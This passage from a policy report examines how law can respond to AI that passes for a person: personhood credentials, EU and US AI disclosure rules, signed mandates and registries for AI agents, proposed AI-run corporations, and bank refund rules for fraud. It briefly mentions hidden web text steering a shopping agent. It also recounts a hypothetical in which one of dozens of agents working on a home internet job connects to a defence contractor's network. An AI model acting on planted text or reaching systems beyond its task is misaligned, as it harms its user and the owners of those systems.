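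The paper favours having several competing issuers, although this weakens the limit on accounts per person. If a ticket seller accepts three issuers, one customer can open three accounts. A reseller who runs 5,000 accounts would still need about 1,667 people to enrol, a much greater obstacle than a CAPTCHA. The paper argues for a design but reports no trial, so it is unknown how well the limit would hold in practice.

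### Driver's licences on phones

Adler and colleagues suggest building personhood credentials on documents that governments already issue. The obvious US candidate is the mobile driver's licence, which banks may already accept. In August 2026 Virginia became the 15th state whose residents can put a licence in Apple's phone wallet, but MacRumors' *Apple Wallet Driver's License Feature Just Launched in Virginia* (2026) reports that few places accept it beyond some airport checkpoints, businesses and apps. Three more states should follow soon, according to Christoffel's *Apple Wallet driver's licenses coming to three new states soon* (2026). Chawake's *Why Apple Wallet driver's licenses are not coming to Florida* (2026) reports that Florida will not be among them because of resistance at the highest level of its government.

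A mobile licence works as an identity or attribute credential. To turn it into a personhood credential, a state or a private company would have to add pseudonyms like those Ines used. British Columbia already issues a credential similar to the one Adler and colleagues describe.

### The EU wallet misses its deadline

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which amended the eIDAS rules on signatures, requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet, a free app that holds identity documents, licences and other records. According to the European Parliament's summary, users can choose which facts to share, and the app stays under their "sole control".

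EU member states have until December 24, 2026 to deliver a digital wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Three of the 27 had delivered one by September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). The number had not changed by October 26, according to *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io. Denmark and Italy have usable apps. The OpenID Foundation's *As AltID launches, Danish media seek OIDF view* explains that Denmark's AltID, released in June, can prove age and identity but does not yet do everything the EU requires. It also explains that other member states need not trust AltID until Denmark formally notifies it. Germany plans to launch its wallet on January 2, 2027.

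On December 2 a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, and that the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements (Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026)). The official's count is lower than the tracker's, probably because an app can be available before it is complete or certified. Wallets from different countries also have trouble working together. In tests that Biometric Update describes, 74% of 570 exchanges between systems succeeded, but only 44% of 101 tests against the EU's model software did.

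The wallet may not limit people to one account per website. The regulation lets users create pseudonyms, which protects their privacy, but a website that wants one account per person needs a pseudonym that the user cannot replace. The digital rights group epicenter.works complained in its *eIDAS quick analysis* (2024) that the detailed rules had not adopted its recommendations on a right to use pseudonyms. A state could protect privacy and still allow such a limit with a calculation like the one in Ines's phone, which gives her a fixed pseudonym for each website without naming her.

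### World ID and the iris

World ID, the largest personhood system, does not start from government documents. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a company that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded. The 2024 proposal had three corresponding authors, two of whom also worked at OpenAI. The paper discloses the connection and says that it does not endorse World ID.

To enrol, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs her irises and turns their pattern into a code. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, her phone receives a credential that works much like Ines's.

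Checking that someone has not already signed up is much harder than matching a face to a passport, because the software must compare each newcomer with every earlier member. World, which scans irises, had six million sign-ups by July 2024. To wrongly reject fewer than one newcomer in 100 at that size, the software must mistake two people for the same person less than once in 600 million comparisons. Irises vary enough to make such rates plausible, which is the main argument for scanning them.

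Regulators objected soon after World started scanning. Kenya suspended it in August 2023. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop in March 2024, after complaints, including some about the scanning of minors. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner did the same two months later, finding that World did not need people's face images, partly because staff at the scanning sites could already see that participants were human. But staff cannot see whether someone has already enrolled at another site, which is what the iris code is meant to detect.

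World also gave cryptocurrency to people who signed up. In January 2025, Brazil's regulator banned payments for iris scans because they could undermine free consent. That May, a Kenyan court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected in Kenya.

The hardest dispute is over deletion. In December 2024 Bavaria's data protection authority ordered World to give people an effective way to erase their data. If World erases a woman's iris code completely, she can enrol again and get a second credential, but if it keeps enough to recognize her, it has not fully erased her data. World now splits the codes into encrypted fragments held by separate organizations, which lowers the risk of a leak but does not remove this conflict. A system based on passports has a milder version of the problem because it can keep the document number instead of a measurement of anyone's body.

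World is now selling to companies. Its foundation raised $52.5 million in July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026). In October, World launched tools for banks that combine liveness checks, credentials and verification of AI agents, according to Singal's *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (2026). A personhood credential alone cannot satisfy a bank's duty to identify its customers, because it hides the holder's name, but it could help a bank notice when one person applies for many accounts.

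### Selling, lending and stealing a credential

People can sell or lend a credential, and poor people have the most reason to do so. In 2023, press reports described buyers in China paying as little as $30 for World IDs that people in other countries had enrolled for.

Having to pay for credentials still deters some abuse. If each net neutrality comment had required a different person's credential at $20, the broadband industry group's $4.2 million would have bought 210,000 comments instead of more than 8.5 million. Credentials protect tickets less well, because a reseller who borrows one for $50 still keeps $150 of a $200 profit.

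Renewal limits the theft and sale of credentials, but it conflicts with privacy. If the province keeps no record of which key belongs to Ines, it cannot cancel her key when a thief takes her phone. It can instead make every credential expire after 90 days, so a thief can use a stolen one for 45 days on average. Renewal must require something the thief does not have, such as her passport, or he will renew it himself. If the province does record which key is hers, it can cancel the key at once. It still could not connect the key to her pseudonyms, but it would hold a list of everyone who has enrolled.

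### Handing a credential to an AI agent

Ines could also let an AI agent use her credential to post on the forum. Adler and colleagues see this partly as a benefit, because the forum would know that a real person is behind the agent and could suspend her if the agent misbehaves. The limit would still work, because her agent would have only one account.

But it defeats any rule that requires her own attention. A dating site that promises conversations between humans can tell from the credential that Ines enrolled, but not that she is writing the messages. Adler and colleagues suggest that such a site look for other signs, such as activity at all hours, but this is a weak test because an agent can be active only at ordinary hours. A credential can replace proxies for how many people took part, but not for what they thought.

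### Issuers and people without documents

An issuer could refuse credentials to dissidents, or secretly create credentials for people who do not exist. The privacy features make fake credentials harder to detect, since nobody can trace how they are used. Auditors can make a rough check by comparing the number of publicly listed keys with the population. In a province of four million adults, they would notice 4.5 million keys, but 10,000 extra keys would not stand out. Independent audits and competing issuers reduce the danger, and a person refused by one issuer could apply to another.

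Once most people carry an identity credential, a website that needs only proof of personhood may ask for a name because that is convenient. Comments without any credential may also start to look suspect, which would harm people such as a nurse who reports her hospital anonymously. EU law addresses part of this by keeping its digital identity wallet voluntary, according to a summary by EUR-Lex. India's Supreme Court similarly ruled that banks may not require the country's biometric identity number to open an account.

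Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may find it hard to get or keep one. Others have documents but no smartphone. Biometric enrolment and vouching would reach some of these people, and a service can offer another route to those without a credential. That route has to be slower or involve closer checks, because otherwise impostors will use it. A benefits office might interview applicants who have no credential, and would need enough staff to see them promptly.

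### The first check

A credential is only as reliable as the identity check done before it is issued. If the province had let people enrol with a scanned identity card and a selfie, the man who opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO could have obtained dozens of credentials, and each would have passed every later test because its cryptography would have been genuine. If one enrolment in 1,000 is false, a province that enrols four million adults issues 4,000 false credentials that every website accepts.

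Using a single check concentrates the risk, but it also lets a province check each person far more carefully than a forum or a bank can, because the result will serve for years. Reading a passport's chip can draw on an earlier meeting with an official, although not every country meets its passport applicants. Enrolling people in person prevents the use of fake video feeds. A lookalike with a stolen card or a corrupt clerk could still get a false enrolment through, but only at a pace that AI cannot speed up.

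### Going back to the counter

Legislators could instead require people to appear in person for every important act, but this would cost much more. Suppose a visit takes two hours of a person's time, worth $20 an hour, and 15 minutes of a clerk's, worth $60 an hour. Each visit would then cost $55, and someone who needs ten identity checks a year would make 50 visits in five years, at a total cost of $2,750.

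| | In person every time | In person once, then a credential | Remote every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of visits over five years | $2,750 | $55 | Nothing |
| Against a face swap | Stops it | Stops it at enrolment, and later a thief needs the phone and its PIN | Depends on detection |
| Against pressure from a relative | A clerk may notice | A clerk may notice, but only at enrolment | Someone on a video call may notice |
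| Whom it shuts out | People who cannot travel, are abroad or cannot take time off | People who cannot manage one visit, or have no phone or documents | People with no phone or documents, or whose faces the software misreads |

The burden in the first column falls most heavily on bedridden people, carers and people in remote places, such as the psychiatric patient in rural Nevada. A single visit is much easier to arrange. Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, already lets people prove their identity at a post office, and motor vehicle offices could enrol drivers when they come in anyway. Officials could afford one visit to each person who cannot leave home, but not 50.

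Requiring people to appear in person repeatedly is still worthwhile where the danger is pressure rather than impersonation. A nephew who pressures his uncle can unlock the uncle's phone by holding it up to the uncle's face, and the credential will correctly show that the uncle enrolled.

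## Disclosure duties, identification of AI agents and liability for losses

People do not ask callers for a credential when they answer the phone, and few callers could show one. Lawmakers can also respond to AI that passes for a person without requiring people to prove they are human. They can require AI to disclose that it is AI, require an AI agent to show whom it acts for, or decide in advance who pays when a deception succeeds.

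### What the EU requires AI to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. It divides duties between *providers*, which put AI systems on the market, and *deployers*, which use them professionally. This table omits a separate duty concerning systems that read emotions or categorize people using biometric data.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Provider | August 2, 2026 |
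| Mark generated text, sound, pictures and video so that software can recognize them | Provider | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for systems already on the market |
| Label deepfakes so that people can recognize them | Deployer | August 2, 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act in July, set the later date for existing systems and postponed the act's main duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI started on time, though the postponement has led many people to believe that the whole act is on hold. The part of the marking duty that requires watermark detection to work across different systems does not apply until February 2, 2027, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*.

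The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission reads Article 50, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. A provider need not tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is obvious, but the Commission limits this exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt". Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the software an "assistant" is sufficient disclosure. The system must also reveal that it is AI whenever someone asks.

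The Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI covers only direct interaction with it. The duty does not apply when a customer service worker uses AI to draft a reply, then reviews it and sends it himself. It therefore would not help an official find out how little effort went into 10,000 letters that AI drafted and real people approved with a click.

A provider or deployer that breaks Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two. Article 50 does not apply to deployers who use AI for purely personal purposes, such as making a deepfake of a family member for a Christmas card. But the Commission counts any activity that regularly earns a person money as professional, so the duty to label deepfakes appears to cover people who make a living from fraud.

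### Three American states

DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the growing body of US state laws on chatbot disclosure. The laws of California, Maine and Utah differ most in what triggers the duty to disclose.

| | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Anyone who uses a bot online to promote a sale or influence a vote | Intent to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity, in order to deceive them | $2,500 per violation, under the state's general law on unfair competition |
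| Maine | Anyone who uses a bot in trade with consumers | The bot may mislead a consumer into thinking it is human | $10,000 per intentional violation, under the state's law on unfair trade practices |
| Utah | Sellers, and professionals whom the state regulates | A customer asks, or a professional uses AI in a high-risk interaction | $2,500 per violation |

Suppose a furniture shop's website has a chatbot called Jenny, with a photograph of a woman. A customer buys a sofa after talking to Jenny and never asks whether she is real. The shop has probably broken Maine's law, because the name and photograph could mislead a customer and the state does not have to show that anyone was misled. In Utah the shop does not have to disclose that Jenny is a chatbot unless a customer asks. In California someone would have to prove that the shop meant to deceive, and the shop could answer that it chose the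 name to sound friendly.

Maine's trigger is the best of the three for protecting consumers. Utah's law protects only people who are suspicious enough to ask, and a person completely fooled by the software has no reason to. But Utah also has a useful liability rule, under which a business that breaks the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that its AI made the statement.

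Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC can use that ban against companies that hide their use of a chatbot. According to DLA Piper, the FTC would have to show that consumers did not expect the chatbot and that its presence was likely to affect what they did. New York goes further for advertisements by requiring companies to disclose a "synthetic performer", an invented human being who appears to act in the advertisement.

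### Synthetic voices on the telephone

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls from a clone of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. The FCC ruled the next month that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Congress wrote the act with recordings and early speech machines in mind. With some exceptions, it bans using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call homes and mobile phones unless the person called has agreed. The caller must also identify itself at the start of the message.

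People who receive an unlawful call can sue for $500, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law, so a company that makes 10,000 such calls could owe $5 million or more. The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million under a different law, which bans false caller identification. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that trial courts need not accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 act, so a judge could reject its view that the act covers AI voices. That seems unlikely, because a synthetic voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word.

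The act requires the consent of the person called, even when the caller has a good reason for using a synthetic voice. If a man who cannot speak had his AI agent ring a plumber's mobile phone, a strict reading would treat the call like a robocall. In August 2024 the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities and a duty to disclose AI-generated calls.

### Will criminals disclose?

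A thief who clones a daughter's voice to steal from her mother will not disclose that he is using AI. Disclosure laws will rarely stop this kind of fraud directly, so they need another justification.

Part of that case is that lawful, identifiable companies with assets and regulators run most of the chatbots and voice agents that people meet. These companies have reasons to let customers believe a human is listening, because people may trust a human more or stay on the line longer. A disclosure duty works on them the same way as California's ban on chatbots that imply they hold a medical licence.

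A disclosure duty also makes silence an offence in itself. Suppose a company uses undeclared AI voices to sell funeral plans to 100,000 pensioners. To prove ordinary fraud, a prosecutor needs victims who remember what the voice promised and can show that the promises were false. Under a law like Maine's, the prosecutor has to show that a machine spoke, that listeners might have taken it for a person, and that nobody told them otherwise. The company's own call logs could prove most of that.

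This reply works only once investigators have found the caller, and a gang that operates from abroad through rented telephone numbers is as hard to find as before. Placing the duty on providers, as the EU does, helps a little because providers are easier to find. A criminal then has to remove the announcement from the software he buys, or choose software that never had one. The EU duty also covers open-source systems, but anyone with the code can delete the announcement.

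Disclosure can also make AI agents that don't identify themselves more convincing. Suppose a woman receives 1,000 calls, of which 600 come from people, 390 from lawful AI agents and 10 from criminals' AI agents. If no agent discloses that it is AI, 60% of the callers who don't mention AI are human. If only the lawful agents disclose it, 98% are. She then has good reason to trust these callers more, which helps the criminals. The effect may be small, since most listeners already mistake a good voice clone for a human voice.

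Disclosure also puts honest agents at a disadvantage. If every lawful agent introduces itself as AI, a telephone company that ends calls that use synthetic speech can do so more easily. A disclosure duty therefore needs to come with a rule that stops essential services from refusing an agent merely because it has said it is AI.

### A new offence for deepfake fraud

Two US senators, Tim Sheehy and Lisa Blunt Rochester, have proposed punishing fraud rather than the failure to disclose the use of AI. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Fraud Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), would make it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to pose as someone in a "digital impersonation" with intent to defraud a person of money, a document or anything else of value. It covers convincing fakes of both real people and "an imaginary individual". Because the bill requires intent to defraud, it would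 not criminalize honest delegation, such as a woman sending an AI avatar to sell her own house.

Federal law already punishes wire fraud with up to 20 years in prison, whatever tools the criminal uses, so the new crime would add little to the sentence. The bill's civil part would change more, because the FTC's 2024 impersonation rule covers businesses and government agencies but not private people. Under the bill, the FTC could treat a deepfake of someone's grandson as a rule violation and seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The bill would also apply to offenders abroad, although enforcement would still depend on catching them.

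The definition has two gaps. It covers only pictures and sound, so it excludes love letters that a language model writes in the name of an invented widow. It also requires that a reasonable person could not tell the fake from the real thing, so a clumsy fake that fools a confused old man might not count, even though he loses as much as he would to a convincing one. The bill would be better if it dropped this test of quality and relied on its existing requirement that the offender meant the fake to deceive.

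The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Scam Prevention Act*, a separate bill from Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito, puts Americans' 2024 losses to telephone and text scams at more than $1.4 billion. That figure includes scams that did not use AI.

### An agent that shows whom it acts for

A caller that discloses it is AI may still not reveal whose AI it is. The European Commission reads Article 50 as requiring an AI agent to disclose "the person on whose behalf" it acts, as well as its artificial nature. The article mentions only the artificial nature, so a provider could challenge the addition in court. The duty also covers only contact with human beings, so an agent buying from a shop's software does not have to disclose anything under Article 50 if no person reads the exchange.

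Software can prove more to other software than a spoken announcement proves to a person. Suppose Hugh has an AI agent buy him a washing machine under the following scheme.

1. Hugh proves his identity once to a registry, for example with a mobile driver's licence. The registry records that a particular cryptographic key belongs to his agent.
2. He approves a mandate for one washing machine, at no more than $700, valid until Friday. His phone signs it.
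3. The agent chooses a machine for $640. It sends the shop the order, the mandate and a signature made with its own key.
4. The shop's software tests the signatures, compares the order with the mandate, and asks the registry whether Hugh has cancelled it.

| What the shop can check | What the shop cannot check |
|---|---|
| The registry enrolled someone as the agent's owner | Whether the registry enrolled the right person |
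| Hugh's phone signed the mandate | Whether Hugh was holding the phone |
| The order is within the mandate's limits | Whether he would have wanted this machine |
| The agent's key signed the order | Whether hidden text on a web page had steered the agent |
| Hugh had not cancelled the mandate | Whether he knew by then that something had gone wrong |

The limit fails if a faulty agent sends the same mandate to ten shops at once. Each shop receives a valid order for $640 and cannot see the other orders, so Hugh owes $6,400. To prevent this, either the registry has to mark the mandate as used after one sale, or his card company has to refuse payments that would take the total above $700.

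The scheme would still settle most disputes over contracts that AI agents sign, because the shop has Hugh's instructions before it ships anything. If the agent orders a $900 machine and the shop accepts, the shop cannot claim it had no way to know his limit. The registry could give the shop a number instead of his name and reveal the name only if a dispute arises, which would keep shops from building a record of everything he buys.

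Agents also hand work to other agents. Hugh's agent might pass the search to a specialist agent and let it spend up to $650. A careful shop should then check both grants, because an agent with authority to spend $700 cannot validly give another authority to spend $2,000. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that common standards handle one such step well, but that no deployed standard can verify a longer chain. It also reports that only 21.9% of organizations give their agents an identity of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys, which do not show which agent did what.

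### Companies run by AI

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that identifying an agent's owner will not be enough. They distinguish *thin identity*, which links an AI's action to a responsible human, from *thick identity*, which tells one AI agent apart from another so that the law can punish the right one. Thick identity is difficult because an AI system can copy itself, split a job among the copies and shut them down afterwards. In the paper's opening story, a user asks an AI to speed up their home internet connection. Of the dozens of agents from several companies that become involved, one connects to a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which one.

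Their solution is the *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, which could own property, make contracts and face lawsuits in its own name like an ordinary company. Identifiable humans would own it, but AI systems would run it. Each A-corp would have a unique digital certificate, and the law would recognize an act as the A-corp's only if it carried that certificate. The AI manager could give subordinate agents narrow permissions, for example to spend $700 but not to borrow.

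Certificates and registered owners provide thin identity, and Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives for thick identity. Every AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, and would hold them through an A-corp. An AI manager that gave control to an agent with different goals could lose those resources. Badly managed A-corps would run out of money, leaving those that pursue one coherent set of goals. Such an A-corp would avoid harming people to avoid paying damages, even if no AI in it cared about the law.

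The certificate and the registered owner each make sense on their own. If Hugh's agent had to carry a certificate for its order to count, a shop that shipped goods without one could not enforce the sale, so shops would turn uncertified agents away without an inspector telling them to. The rule would need an exception for customers who try to exploit it. Otherwise someone could send an uncertified agent to buy shares, keep them if the price rose and disown the order if it fell.

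The argument from incentives is weaker, because damages deter an A-corp only up to what it owns. Suppose one holds $500 and could earn $5,000 from a risky shortcut that has a one in ten chance of causing $100,000 of harm. It can lose at most its $500, so its expected gain is large, even though the expected harm to others is $10,000. Arbel and colleagues would let courts pursue human owners who could reasonably have prevented the harm. Requiring A-corps to hold capital or insurance in proportion to their activities would do more. As with any credential, the registered owner could also be an impostor.

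### Keeping the agent attached to a legal person

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) proposes an Autonomy Under Law Architecture. An independent registry would list an AI agent as a legal object, not a legal person, and attach it to one or more existing persons, such as a company or an individual. Machine-readable legal documents would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each act against them and the law in force at that time before the act goes ahead. The responsible person could revoke the agent's authority at any moment.

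Blycha and colleagues observe that today's technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. A shop could therefore confirm an agent's permissions without knowing whether the person who granted them had the right to do so.

Software can easily test some legal limits, such as a spending cap or an expiry date. It is harder to test whether a price is misleading or a customer is vulnerable, because that depends on facts the software may not have and on judgements that courts reach only later. Blycha and colleagues say the architecture's limits include drafting, agents outside the framework and remaining liability under ordinary law, and they list testing it in practice among the open questions. The architecture is therefore most convincing for simple, frequent transactions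 such as Hugh's, where three numbers in a mandate cover most of what needs checking.

Governments have so far done less than either proposal would require. In the United States, NIST has published a concept paper on agent identity, and its AI standards centre began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Otsuka and colleagues note that the concept paper gives no guidance on implementation. In Asia, Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and China has drafted rules that would ban using virtual humans to get past identity checks. Requiring disclosure and banning misuse are both easier than giving every legitimate agent a way to prove whose it is.

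### Making banks refund victims

Reformers can also decide who bears the loss when a deception succeeds. Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should usually fall on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice on the telephone, that is rarely the victim, who has only a few minutes to judge a single call. Her bank sees millions of payments, and the bank that receives the money can see, for example, that a week-old account has collected £40,000 from strangers.

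Since October 7, 2024, UK banks have had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending money, a crime known as authorised push payment fraud. The victim's bank normally pays within five business days, though it can take up to 35 if it needs to investigate. It then recovers half from the bank that received the money.

A bank that opens an account for an impostor, as ABN AMRO did, usually loses little, because criminals use the account to steal from other banks' customers. Under the UK rule, it would pay half of every refund to those customers, so better identity checks would save it money.

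The rule covers only transfers within the UK through two payment systems, not card payments, cash, cryptocurrency or payments abroad. It protects only individuals, very small businesses and small charities. The maximum is £85,000 per claim, and banks may deduct up to £100. They can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning about that payment, unless the customer was vulnerable. Better deepfakes should make gross negligence harder for banks to prove, since a customer who believes a voice that sounds like his daughter's is not being careless.

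The Arup transfers would fall outside the rule even if the employee had been in London, because Arup is too large. This exclusion is defensible, since a company can require a second person to approve large payments.

In the rule's first three months, banks returned 86% of the money lost in the cases it covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reports that banks returned 62% of all such losses in 2023, but that figure includes payments the rule does not cover. Losses rose by 12% to £257.5 million in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while the number of cases fell. These totals also include payments outside the rule, and fraud might have risen faster without it. So far, the rule has clearly shifted losses from victims to banks, but it is uncertain whether it has reduced the total.

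Splitting the cost of refunds equally between the two banks may be part of the reason banks let some scams through. Suppose a bank can stop a £2,400 scam only by ringing 500 genuine customers about their payments, at £3 a call. The calls would cost £1,500, which is less than the scam but more than the bank's £1,200 share of the refund, so the bank saves money by not making them. A regulator could instead divide each refund according to which bank missed the clearer warning, but the banks would then argue over every case.

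Other companies could prevent some of these scams too. Under Singapore's framework for phishing scams, a bank pays if it failed in its specified duties. If the bank met its duties but a telecom company failed in its own, the telecom company pays. In the EU, negotiators agreed in November 2025 that banks must refund customers tricked by someone posing as their bank, and that online platforms that leave up fraudulent content after a warning must repay the banks. Sellers of voice-cloning tools could also be made liable, because they could check that a speaker has agreed before copying her voice. A victim would have to show which tool made the fake, and the EU's marking duty could help if the mark can still be detected after a phone call.

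### American law on deceived customers

The US Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a consumer's loss from an "unauthorized" transfer, meaning one that someone else starts without her permission. Federal law gives her hardly any protection if she is tricked into making the transfer herself, because that transfer counts as authorized.

| What happens | US consumer | UK consumer |
|---|---|---|
| A thief steals her login and sends himself money | Loses up to $50 if she reports it within two business days of learning of the theft, and possibly more if she is slower | Refund, unless she was grossly negligent |
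| A thief poses as her bank, gets a login code from her and sends himself money | Same protection, because he obtained access by fraud | Refund, unless she was grossly negligent |
| A thief with her daughter's cloned voice persuades her to send the money | No general federal right to a refund | Refund up to £85,000 |

The second and third thieves tell much the same kind of lie, but an American victim's rights depend on whether the thief or the victim sent the payment. That distinction made sense when the main danger was a stolen bank card. It works badly against cloned voices, because criminals can choose the version of the scam in which the victim sends the payment.

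Zelle, a payment network owned by large US banks, has had its own rules since 2023 requiring members to refund victims of some impostor scams. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued the network's operator and three of the banks in December 2024 over their handling of fraud, but dropped the case in March 2025.

American banks object that a rule like the UK's would make customers careless and invite false claims. The UK rule partly addresses this through its deduction and its exception for gross negligence. Honest customers also face delayed payments and extra questions because of the rule. Someone moving her savings to buy a house will find that annoying, but the delay harms her much less than a successful scam harms its victim.

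### When the criminal deceives the agent

Reimbursement rules also assume that a human makes the payment. The UK rule covers fraud that deceives "a consumer" into sending money. Suppose a fake shop tricks Hugh's AI agent into paying £600 for a washing machine that does not exist. Hugh was asleep and was not himself deceived, so his bank could argue that the rule does not apply. American law raises a similar problem. A payment is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the means of access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Hugh gave his agent those means, but an AI agent is not a "person", so this exception may not apply.

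Regulators could treat a deception of the agent as a deception of its owner. That would give people who use agents the same protection as people who shop for themselves. It would also make banks cover losses caused by badly designed agents, so a bank should be able to recover the money from the agent's provider if a reasonably secure agent would have noticed the fraud. Blycha and colleagues note that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal refused to let Air Canada treat its chatbot as a separate party responsible for its own statements.

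The reforms suit different uses of AI.

| Reform | Impersonation | Synthetic persons | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI must declare itself | Little help, because the thief stays silent | Good against companies that invent human staff | Works if services cannot refuse a declared agent |
| A crime of deepfake fraud | Covers faces and voices | Covers faces and voices, but not text | Leaves honest users alone |
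| Agents must show whom they act for | Stops a stranger's agent from claiming to be the victim's, unless he controls her phone | Only as good as the registry's identity check | Best fit |
| Banks must refund deceived customers | Best fit | Refunds a customer whom an invented seller cheats, but not a bank that lends to an invented borrower | Unclear when the criminal deceives the agent |
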